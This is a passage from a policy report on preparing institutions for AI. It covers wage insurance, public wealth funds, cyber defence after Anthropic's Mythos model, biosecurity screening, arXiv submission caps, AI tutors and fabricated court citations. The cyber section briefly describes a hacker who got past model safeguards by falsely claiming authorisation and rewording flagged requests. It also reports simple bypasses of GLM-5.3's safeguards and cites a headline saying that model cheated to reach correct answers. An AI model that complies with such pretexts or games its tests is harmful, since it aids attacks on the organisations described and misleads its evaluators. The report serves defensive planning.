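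| US wage insurance | Employment 8–17 percentage points higher in the first two years, and about $18,000 more in total earnings over four years |
| Canadian wage insurance | Full-time employment about 4 percentage points higher within 26 weeks |

Trade Adjustment Assistance included income support as well as courses, so its result does not show the effect of training alone. Workers also gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, which people without savings could not do without support. The industry programmes did best, but they screened their applicants and mostly served low-wage workers, so they may work less well for a 55-year-old accounts clerk. A government that expanded them quickly might also not find enough good trainers or employers with vacancies.

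The US wage insurance study has the most encouraging result for older workers. Hyman, Kovak and Leive estimate that the scheme paid for itself, because people returned to work sooner, claimed less in benefits and paid more tax. The effect in Canada was smaller, which is a reason to expect less from a scheme open to everyone. Wage insurance also pays nothing to someone who cannot find a job, so it suits concentrated job loss better than a lasting fall in demand for labour.

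A sensible plan would offer both training and wage insurance and measure the results. When there are more applicants than training places, a state could allocate the places by lottery and compare the later earnings of applicants who won places with those of applicants who didn't. It would then know which courses to expand if job losses grew. The state would need to decide on wage insurance in advance, because the payment encourages people to take a new job early, and a scheme that starts a year after a layoff comes too late for that.

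### Why a plan should not require proof that AI caused a job loss

Trade Adjustment Assistance is a natural model for an AI programme, but it paid workers only after an investigator found that foreign trade had contributed to their job losses. Workers with similar cases could get different decisions depending on the investigator, and Hyman's comparison was possible only because of those differences. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when its authorisation lapsed.

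The same test would be harder to apply to AI. Customs records show how many goods entered a country, but no public record shows which tasks a chatbot took over. A company that has bought no AI might still dismiss staff because it lost customers to a rival that uses it. If AI keeps a graduate from being hired at all, there is no employer to question about the cause.

SB 951 suggests what arguments would follow because, as Littler points out, the law does not define "in substantial part". In California, a mistake about whether the phrase applies affects only a notice, but workers and employers would dispute the decision if a family's benefits depended on it.

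Employers already dispute many unemployment claims, because in most states their taxes rise when former staff receive benefits. According to Munis, about a quarter of applicants say their employer tried to contest their claim. Testing whether AI caused a job loss would give employers something else to contest and delay payments further.

Without a test of whether AI caused each job loss, the government spends more because it also pays people who lost their jobs for other reasons. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs in a region that has passed a threshold, AI caused 30,000 of the losses, and support costs $5,000 per person. Paying everyone would cost $500 million, while paying only those who lost their jobs to AI would cost $150 million. But no perfect test exists, and the other 70,000 people also need help in a region with few vacancies.

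Officials can save money by basing support on facts that are easier to check than whether AI eliminated a particular worker's job. Wage insurance could depend on how much a person's pay fell, and training money on whether vacancies in the old occupation have disappeared. The government would still want research on how many jobs AI has removed in total, to help decide whether to tax AI companies to pay for the support.

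### Public wealth funds

If employers permanently needed much less labour, helping people find other jobs would not be enough, and many would need income from another source. A public wealth fund invests on behalf of citizens and can pay them a share of the returns. OpenAI's proposed fund would buy stakes in AI companies and other firms that use AI, so that everyone would benefit from their growth.

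Alaska has run a similar program with its oil revenue for decades. Voters approved the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, and residents received their first dividend, of $1,000, in 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. This is weak evidence of how people would behave if they lived on dividends, because the payment is only one or two thousand dollars a year.

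The main difficulty is how large the fund would have to be. If a US fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need about $6.75 trillion to give 270 million adults $1,000 a year each. To pay them $1,000 a month, it would need $81 trillion, more than twice what the US economy produces in a year. Norway passed the law for its oil fund in 1990 but made the first deposit only in 1996. A government that waited for mass unemployment before starting a fund would therefore have to support people from taxes for many years.

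Salvaggio criticises OpenAI for leaving the fund's workings vague and tying social programmes to the AI industry's success. But that tie could also mean the fund pays out more when more people need the money. The companies that own or use AI may become much more profitable if it replaces many workers, while if AI falls short of expectations, the fund will earn less but most people will keep their wages. This would not work if competition pushed AI companies' prices down until little profit remained, which is a good reason to include other firms in the fund.

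Owning AI companies would also give the government a financial reason not to regulate them. If it delayed a dangerous model, the fund might lose billions of dollars and citizens might receive smaller dividends. Norway reduces this conflict by holding small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, but a US fund for AI would have to invest heavily at home. Congress could give the fund non-voting shares and appoint an independent manager, though voters would still see their dividends fall when regulators acted.

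## Plans for cyberattacks and biological threats

Defences against cyberattacks and biological threats have to be ready before a capability spreads, unlike aid for people who lose their jobs. A single release of a pathogen could start an epidemic. In 2026 one AI company deliberately gave defenders a head start, which makes cybersecurity the best available test of the adaptation buffer.

### What Claude Mythos could do

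On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

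An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a clear jump in the AI model's ability to write exploits. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding software flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but these organisations had also begun spending much more on looking for flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data whose maintainers had already tried other AI scanners.

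An improved ability to write exploits is dangerous even if attackers find no new flaws, because it leaves everyone else less time to install a fix once a flaw becomes public.

### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It called this Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

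By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
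| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and at least high severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the flaws reported to them. That share was likely to rise, because many still had most of the customary 90 days left to fix them, but some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. A fix took two weeks on average. Companies fixing their own code were faster, and used a public Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

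A government that copies Glasswing should spend much of the money on people who check reports and write fixes, because scanning alone would lengthen the queue of reports waiting for them.

### How long the head start lasted

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight rival came sooner. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. That was 143 days, or just under five months, after Glasswing began.

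In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that the models the company had warned about "have now arrived". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open models, but outside testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

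Whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos depends on the test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark of browser exploits, and Mythos in 56. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that on Epoch's wider index, GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which, counting back from August, was before Mythos. GLM-5.3 also takes up at least 217 GB, too much for most home computers, though an attacker can rent a larger computer.

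For some kinds of exploit, then, the head start lasted less than five months. That was long enough to find thousands of flaws and fix many of them, but it was only a fifth of the time the water companies in the earlier example would need to replace their control software.

There was hardly any head start for ordinary hacking. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little skill who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both public models from late 2025. The hacker told the models that the targets had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten violations, and the hacker got around each one by using milder wording. Uren concludes that governments should worry less about restricting models and more about securing their own and private systems.

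### Organisations outside the project

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are most at risk. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, and accept that restricting access might help for a short time.

Anthropic mostly chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on a typical new partner could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, since one repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs it. But a small hospital benefits only if somebody there installs the updates, which isn't possible for a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues them.

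In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals. They can apply for one of three levels of access, but a school without security staff has nobody who can do so.

### The British warning and the attack on the benefits department

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual review on 3 November 2026. The agency said that by 2028 criminals or states will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Its head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. He blamed weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" more than new methods of attack, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

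The review's figures did not yet show such a rise. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, while POST, the UK Parliament's science office, gives 204 for the previous review. The two reviews may not classify incidents the same way.

The increase came just after the period ended. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Many attackers use programs such as ARTEX, which let AI models run conventional security-testing tools, study the results and try again. These programs mostly exploit default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. One security firm found more than 8,000 machines running them. Attackers often use them with open models, but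 the timing alone does not show that GLM-5.3 caused the rise.

On the night of Thursday 26 November, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an attempt to break into its systems. It took a range of online services down as a precaution, and several were still offline on Saturday, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued as normal, and the department had found no evidence that personal details had leaked.

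Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", according to WSOC-TV (2026). The government has not said who the attackers were, which tools they used or how they used them, so the incident is weak evidence about what AI can do.

It is better evidence about resilience. The department kept its most important service running but had to shut down others as a precaution. Trevor Dearing of the security firm Illumio praised the quick shutdown in ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*. He added that organisations often resort to this because they cannot contain an attacker, and that public networks are full of old, interconnected systems in which nobody can be sure how far the attacker has got.

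These attacks also show a limit of Glasswing. Its partners looked for unknown flaws in major software, but finding those flaws doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a leaked password.

### Cyber defences by lead time

The table sorts the main defences by how long they take. The times are rough estimates, except for the five years given for Cyber Shield, the British government's automated defence programme.

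| Defence | Time needed | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Install fixes quickly, replace weak passwords, test backups, rehearse an attack | Days to months | Now |
| Disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor | Days to weeks | Now if the service can run without the connection. Otherwise, when an open-weight model can complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended network |
| Pay for AI scanning and repair staff at hospitals, schools and small agencies | Months | When a closed model can complete the same attack, as Mythos did in April 2026 |
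| Replace old control systems | Two years or more | When forecasters see a 10–20% chance that attackers will have the capability before the work is finished |
| Build automated national defences | Five years | Now, in stages |
| Prove that widely used software has no memory errors | Once decades of expert work, now much less | Now |

The first row needs no trigger because ordinary criminals already exploit these weaknesses. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of real accounts.

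Replacing old systems has become more urgent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not show a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

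If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone could have a model this capable by the middle of 2027, but a two-year replacement programme started now would not finish until the end of 2028. Until then, organisations will have to disconnect some old systems or put a well-secured gateway in front of them.

The NCSC now advises fixing flaws in connected systems within hours. That is hard for a hospital, because an untested update could stop a medical device from working, a problem attackers do not have. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that automated defence will lag behind automated attack because organisations have to agree on what a system may do without approval. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk actions, such as advising staff.

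Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend security duties to new sectors, has moved more slowly. It was before the House of Commons in May 2026, and at the end of November the government still planned to pass it.

### Machine-checked software

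Formal verification can show that a program works on every input of a given kind, while testing can show only that it works on the inputs somebody tried. An engineer states a property, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area", and writes a mathematical proof that the code has it. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. Engineers needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that it and its partner Theorem had used Claude to write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude found bugs that it had to fix before a proof was possible.

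This is the clearest example so far of AI speeding up a slow defence. It also removes a whole class of flaws at once, so defenders no longer have to find each one before an attacker does.

The proofs cover less than "123 secure libraries" implies. One of them shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, but only if they run a single thread and the input is below a set size. A proof also covers only the properties someone wrote down, so a library with no memory errors could still reveal a secret through a badly designed feature. Proofs about a library cannot stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller either.

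Hospitals and water companies will not benefit until suppliers build the verified versions into their products and customers install them. A government could speed this up by requiring verified components in the systems it buys. It could start with software that reads data from strangers, such as web addresses, images and network messages.

### Why the limiting steps in biology lie outside the AI model

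A software exploit can work as soon as someone has written it, but a biological attack takes more than information about a pathogen. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker would still need materials, access to specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make each of these harder to acquire without controlling AI, and these obstacles work whichever model the attacker used.

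A randomised trial from 2025 supports this view. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, one group with AI models and the other with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

These percentages amount to about four people versus five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated across all tasks that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The models tested were also more than a year older than those available in December 2026.

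People who are more worried reply that the physical steps are getting easier too. Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site, so they don't have to order it from a company that might refuse. Contract laboratories run experiments for clients who lack the skill or equipment. AI models can now suggest why an experiment failed based on a photograph of it, which used to require an experienced colleague.

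Both sides have reason to support defences at the physical steps. If these steps still hold attackers back, governments should keep them difficult, and if they are getting easier, these defences are more urgent.

### Four defences against an epidemic

The costs below are for the United States, and the building times are rough estimates.

| Defence | Cost | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Low: free software exists, but staff must examine suspicious orders | One or two years for a law and its guidance |
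| Disease surveillance | About $125 million a year for the existing wastewater programme, more for wider sequencing | One to three years |
| Protective equipment | $1.5 billion for reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers, at $30 each | One or two years |
| Faster vaccines | Tens of billions of dollars over a decade | Several years for factories and prototype vaccines |

**Screening** means that a company selling synthetic DNA compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. Voluntary screening is least effective for the customers who most need checking, because they can go to suppliers that save money by skipping it.

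Legal duties to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA remain patchy. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace these rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The UK issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed a legal duty in December 2025.

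Screening also needs regular updates. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. Suppliers then received a patch that caught most of the redesigned versions. A good law would fund this kind of testing and cover machines that make DNA as well as companies that sell it.

**Surveillance** gives earlier warning of an outbreak, whether or not anyone caused it. The US government began a national wastewater programme in September 2020, which mostly tests for known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample costs more but could reveal a new pathogen. If cases double every week, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier lets the response start when a quarter as many people are infected.

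**Protective equipment** works against almost any airborne pathogen, even one that nobody has identified. In March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 masks, but officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable respirators last for years in storage and would let nurses, power station operators and water engineers keep working before a vaccine is available.

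**Vaccines** take longest. In 2020 Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the new coronavirus's genetic sequence, but no government authorised a fully tested vaccine until 326 days after the sequence was published. Trials and manufacturing took up most of that time. Faster design with AI would therefore save little time by itself, for the same reason that AI advice alone does not give an attacker a weapon.

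International health bodies have set a target of 100 days for developing a vaccine. To meet it, governments would need prototype vaccines for each family of viruses, factories that stay in use between epidemics, and trial sites with agreements already in place. A 2021 White House plan put the cost of the vaccine work at $24.2 billion. US policy has since partly reversed. In August 2025, the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

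### Triggers for biological defences

Governments should set up screening and surveillance, stockpile respirators and build vaccine factories without waiting for an AI milestone. Natural epidemics alone could justify much of the cost, and three of the four measures would be of little use if started after an attack.

Triggers suit the measures that burden researchers more, such as licences for DNA-making machines, identity checks at contract laboratories and limits on who can use the most capable biological AI tools. A government could repeat the laboratory trial every year with the newest models, and tighten these rules if the results suggest that AI probably makes novices at least twice as likely to succeed. It should not wait for a statistically significant result, because a trial with so few successes could fail to detect a doubling. The repeat trials would also need many more participants,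 or tasks that more novices can complete.

Another trigger would start the emergency response. If sequencing finds rising levels of an unfamiliar pathogen in several cities' wastewater, officials could release respirators to hospitals and begin designing a vaccine the same week. A false alarm would waste some laboratory work and the money spent moving the respirators. Closing schools or borders would be far more disruptive, so it should wait until doctors have found patients and know how ill they are.

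## Plans for schools, courts, research and elections

Many institutions depend on certain tasks being difficult. Teachers grade essays written at home because a student who understood nothing could not have written one. Judges can read every claim they receive because drafting one takes a lawyer hours, and voters trust a recording of a candidate because few people could fake one. Institutions rarely write these assumptions into their rules, so they may notice one only after AI has made it false.

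### Listing an institution's assumptions

Officials can find these assumptions by following one piece of work through the institution, from arrival to final decision, and asking at each step what would happen if anyone could produce such work in minutes for almost nothing. If the step would fail, it rests on an assumption that needs an indicator, much as RAND's planners attach a signpost to each assumption in an army plan.

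| Practice | What it assumes | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers grade essays written at home | A good essay shows that the student understands the subject | Gap between marks for homework and for supervised exams |
| Volunteers check every paper sent to a research archive | Writing a paper takes weeks | Papers per submitter, and checking time per paper |
| Judges read every filing | Drafting a filing costs time or legal fees | Filings per judge from people without a lawyer |
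| Courts accept a recording if a witness vouches for it | Convincing fakes are hard to make | Share of recordings that the other side disputes |
| Voters judge candidates by video clips | Convincing fakes are hard to make | Confirmed fakes, and hours until a correction |

An institution can also test an assumption directly. In a study published in 2024, University of Reading researchers submitted AI-written answers to the university's own take-home psychology exams under invented names. Markers failed to flag 94% of them, and on average gave them higher grades than real students' work. Repeating this test every year would show a university how far it could trust its take-home exams, which the number of students caught cheating does not show.

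### How arXiv limited research papers

arXiv is an online archive where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is a genuine piece of research, but they do not referee it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains for arXiv that there used to be a practical limit on how many papers one person could produce. Moderators could spot the few people who went far beyond it and restrict them individually. With AI tools, nobody knows where that limit is.

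arXiv had been counting monthly submissions since 1991. The September figures doubled between 2016 and 2024, and then doubled again in two years. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish news report, adds the figure for 2025, which shows that growth was speeding up.

| Month | Submissions | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
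| September 2024 | 20,569 | |
| September 2025 | 26,646 | 30% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 51% |

Gault (2026) reports that in late 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting most review articles and position papers, which are easy to write with AI. From January 2026, new authors needed an endorsement from an established author; previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI text they have not checked. According to Maruccia, moderators look for evidence such as a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. Banned authors can appeal, and must publish in a peer-reviewed venue before returning. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes one critic who doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce such rules on so many papers.

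On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The Russian outlet The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

No published rule had tied the limit to a number of submissions, so it was a late reaction. arXiv could have agreed on the limit in September 2025, when submissions had already risen by 30% in a year, and set the number of submissions that would trigger it.

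### What happened after the limit

Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. At the previous year's pace, submissions would have grown by about 3.5% in a month. The limit may have slowed growth slightly or had no effect, and one month of data is not enough to tell. Comparing October with earlier Octobers would be fairer, since conference deadlines affect when people submit.

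The limit was unlikely to reduce the total much, because it does not affect anyone who submits one or two papers a month. If 1,000 people had each submitted five papers in September, the limit would have stopped 3,000 papers, or about 7% of the total. It is also easy to avoid, because, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out, it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. A group of five could still post ten papers a month.

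Total submissions are also a poor measure of whether the limit saves moderators' time and prevents delays, which is what arXiv wanted. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. If tickets and delays fell after October, the limit could be a success even with record submissions.

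A written trigger for arXiv could use those delays:

If the typical new paper waits more than five working days for a moderator in two consecutive months, the limit falls to one paper per person. It returns to two once the wait has stayed below three days for two months. Both limits expire after a year unless arXiv publishes evidence that they helped.

The expiry date matters because a stopgap can become permanent if nobody has to justify it. This one also burdens honest researchers who publish a lot, and some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were good explanations for their output.

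Even a simple count can mislead. In early 2026 the physicist Peter Woit searched arXiv for papers on theoretical high-energy physics and found 1,192 for December 2025, up from 780 a year earlier. A correction in Woit's *Looks Like it is Happening…* explains that the search used the date of each paper's latest revision. By original submission date, the number rose only from 815 to 855. A trigger set at a 50% increase would have gone off on the first count, even though the corrected increase was about 5%.

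Counts do not measure quality either. One possible indicator of quality is the share of papers that cite nonexistent sources. ChatAI reports that Columbia University researchers checked 2.5 million biomedical papers and found such references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. But this share could fall as models get better at citing real papers, even if the number of AI-written papers keeps rising. Correct papers can also cause problems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that some AI-written papers solve a problem without helping people understand the solution. Software can check whether a proof is valid, but a field still needs people to explain which results matter and why.

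### What homework shows

Unlike arXiv, schools can watch their students work. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 88% of undergraduates said they used generative AI for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier. Teachers can therefore no longer assume a student worked without AI. The survey doesn't measure cheating, though, because many students used AI for permitted purposes such as explaining concepts.

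The gap between homework and exam marks is more informative, and most schools already have the data. If a class's homework average rose from 65% to 80% over two years while its supervised exam average stayed at 62%, homework would no longer be a good guide to what students know. The school could then base more of the grade on supervised exams, writing in class or spoken questions. These take teachers' time. Questioning 150 students for ten minutes each takes 25 hours, so a school might do this once a year and keep homework as ungraded practice.

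### Two trials of AI tutors

AI might also improve teaching. Two trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 got very different results. Google's trial in Sierra Leone used the Guided Learning feature of its Gemini chatbot (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of Khanmigo, the tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy.

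| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary classes | Students in remedial maths at 18 middle schools |
| Use | Teachers planned it into half their lessons for eight weeks | Available during daily practice for two school years |
| Effect, in standard deviations | Maths scores up 0.26 | Maths scores up 0.06–0.08 per school year |

A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and a gain of 0.07 would move them to the 53rd.

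Google equates the gain over eight weeks to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the same gain would equal less time in a school system where students usually learn faster. Google was also testing its own product, though it registered its plans for the trial in advance. Students who began with stronger maths skills gained most, so a country that adopted the tutor to help its weakest students might instead widen the gap between them and stronger students.

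In Tennessee, researchers randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The gains were similar to those expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on other research. Although 96% of students tried the tutor at least once, the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but students' use of it did not detectably change.

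Other schools have had the same difficulty. LA School Report describes a study in which students averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, although schools expected two 30-minute sessions. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around Gemini, 69% of students met their usage target. Higher use is the most obvious explanation for the larger effect there, but the countries, products and usual teaching also differed.

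In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers another figure from the Tennessee trial, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, which is the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. The lower figures include students who left the remedial sessions, often because their scores had improved. They are more useful to a district that wants to estimate the average gain across all the students it enrols. Even by the lower figures, the programme is good value at about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring typically gains about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars. A district could get much of the programme's benefit from the practice exercises alone.

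Badly designed AI help can also do harm. In an earlier experiment that Oreopoulos and Low cite, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutor-style guidance avoided the harm.

### Staging adoption

Because results are this uneven and there is some risk of harm, a ministry should test an AI tutor before buying it for every school. It could start with a one-term trial in a few hundred classes, chosen by lottery from those that volunteer, and compare them with the volunteers that have to wait. Students in both groups would take the same exam without AI. The ministry would also record how much students used the tutor, because a small effect could mean either that the tutor teaches badly or that students rarely used it.

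The first stage has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs about 3,100 students if each student enters the lottery separately. It needs more if whole classes enter together, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results. Adjusting for earlier test scores reduces the number needed.

The ministry should decide before the trial what result would justify expansion. For example, it could require a gain of at least 0.05 standard deviations and no loss among the weakest quarter of students. If the tutor met that standard, the next stage could cover a tenth of schools for a full year, with the lottery continuing among the rest. After a major update to the tutor, the ministry should run a new comparison in some classes, because the trial would have tested an earlier version.

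This is slower than buying the software now, and students who wait may miss a benefit. But a school that dismisses its tutors to pay for software cannot quickly hire them back.

### Fabricated citations in court

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has since built a public database of court decisions that dealt with material fabricated by AI. It held more than 500 cases by November 2025 and has kept growing. The total can only rise, so planners should look at new cases per month. Even that number depends on judges and opposing lawyers noticing the fabrications.

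Punishment has not stopped lawyers from submitting invented citations. In one of two cases that the High Court in London considered in June 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges concluded that guidance alone was not enough and warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. A month later, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines did not deter people.

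Some US judges have required lawyers to certify that a person checked any AI-written text. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed such a rule in 2023 but dropped it the next year after lawyers objected that existing rules already made them responsible for what they file. It would be more useful for court software to look up every citation when a document arrives. This would catch invented cases before a judge relied on them, but not misdescriptions of real cases.

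A surge in competent filings would be harder to handle. AI can help a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer bring a good claim, which courts should welcome, but it can also help one person file 50 weak ones. US federal courts already publish yearly counts of civil cases brought by people without lawyers. These would show an increase but not whether AI caused it. A cap like arXiv's would be unfair because a court cannot turn away someone's third valid claim of the month. Courts could instead hire more clerks when filings per judge pass a set level, and limit only people who have repeatedly filed baseless claims, as many courts already do.

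### Recordings as evidence

In September 2025, a California judge threw out a housing lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. People can also dismiss genuine recordings as fake. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, but the judge rejected the argument.

In August 2025, the committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts published a proposed rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. It had also drafted a rule on deepfakes, but kept it in reserve because few deepfakes had appeared in court. Under that draft, someone who challenged a recording would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find it fake, and the other side would then have to prove that it was more likely genuine than not.

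This is close to a response plan, because the committee has settled the wording before it is urgently needed, but it lacks an indicator and a threshold. Nobody counts how often parties dispute recordings, so the committee will have to rely on anecdotes to decide when "few" has become "many". Clerks could record each dispute and its outcome. The threshold should be low, because a federal rule usually takes about three years to pass through all its stages.

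### Deception in elections

Evidence that AI fakes have changed election results is weak so far. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Many of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly denounced it and Meta removed it from Facebook. She won with 63% of the vote, but the same video might have affected the result of a closer race.

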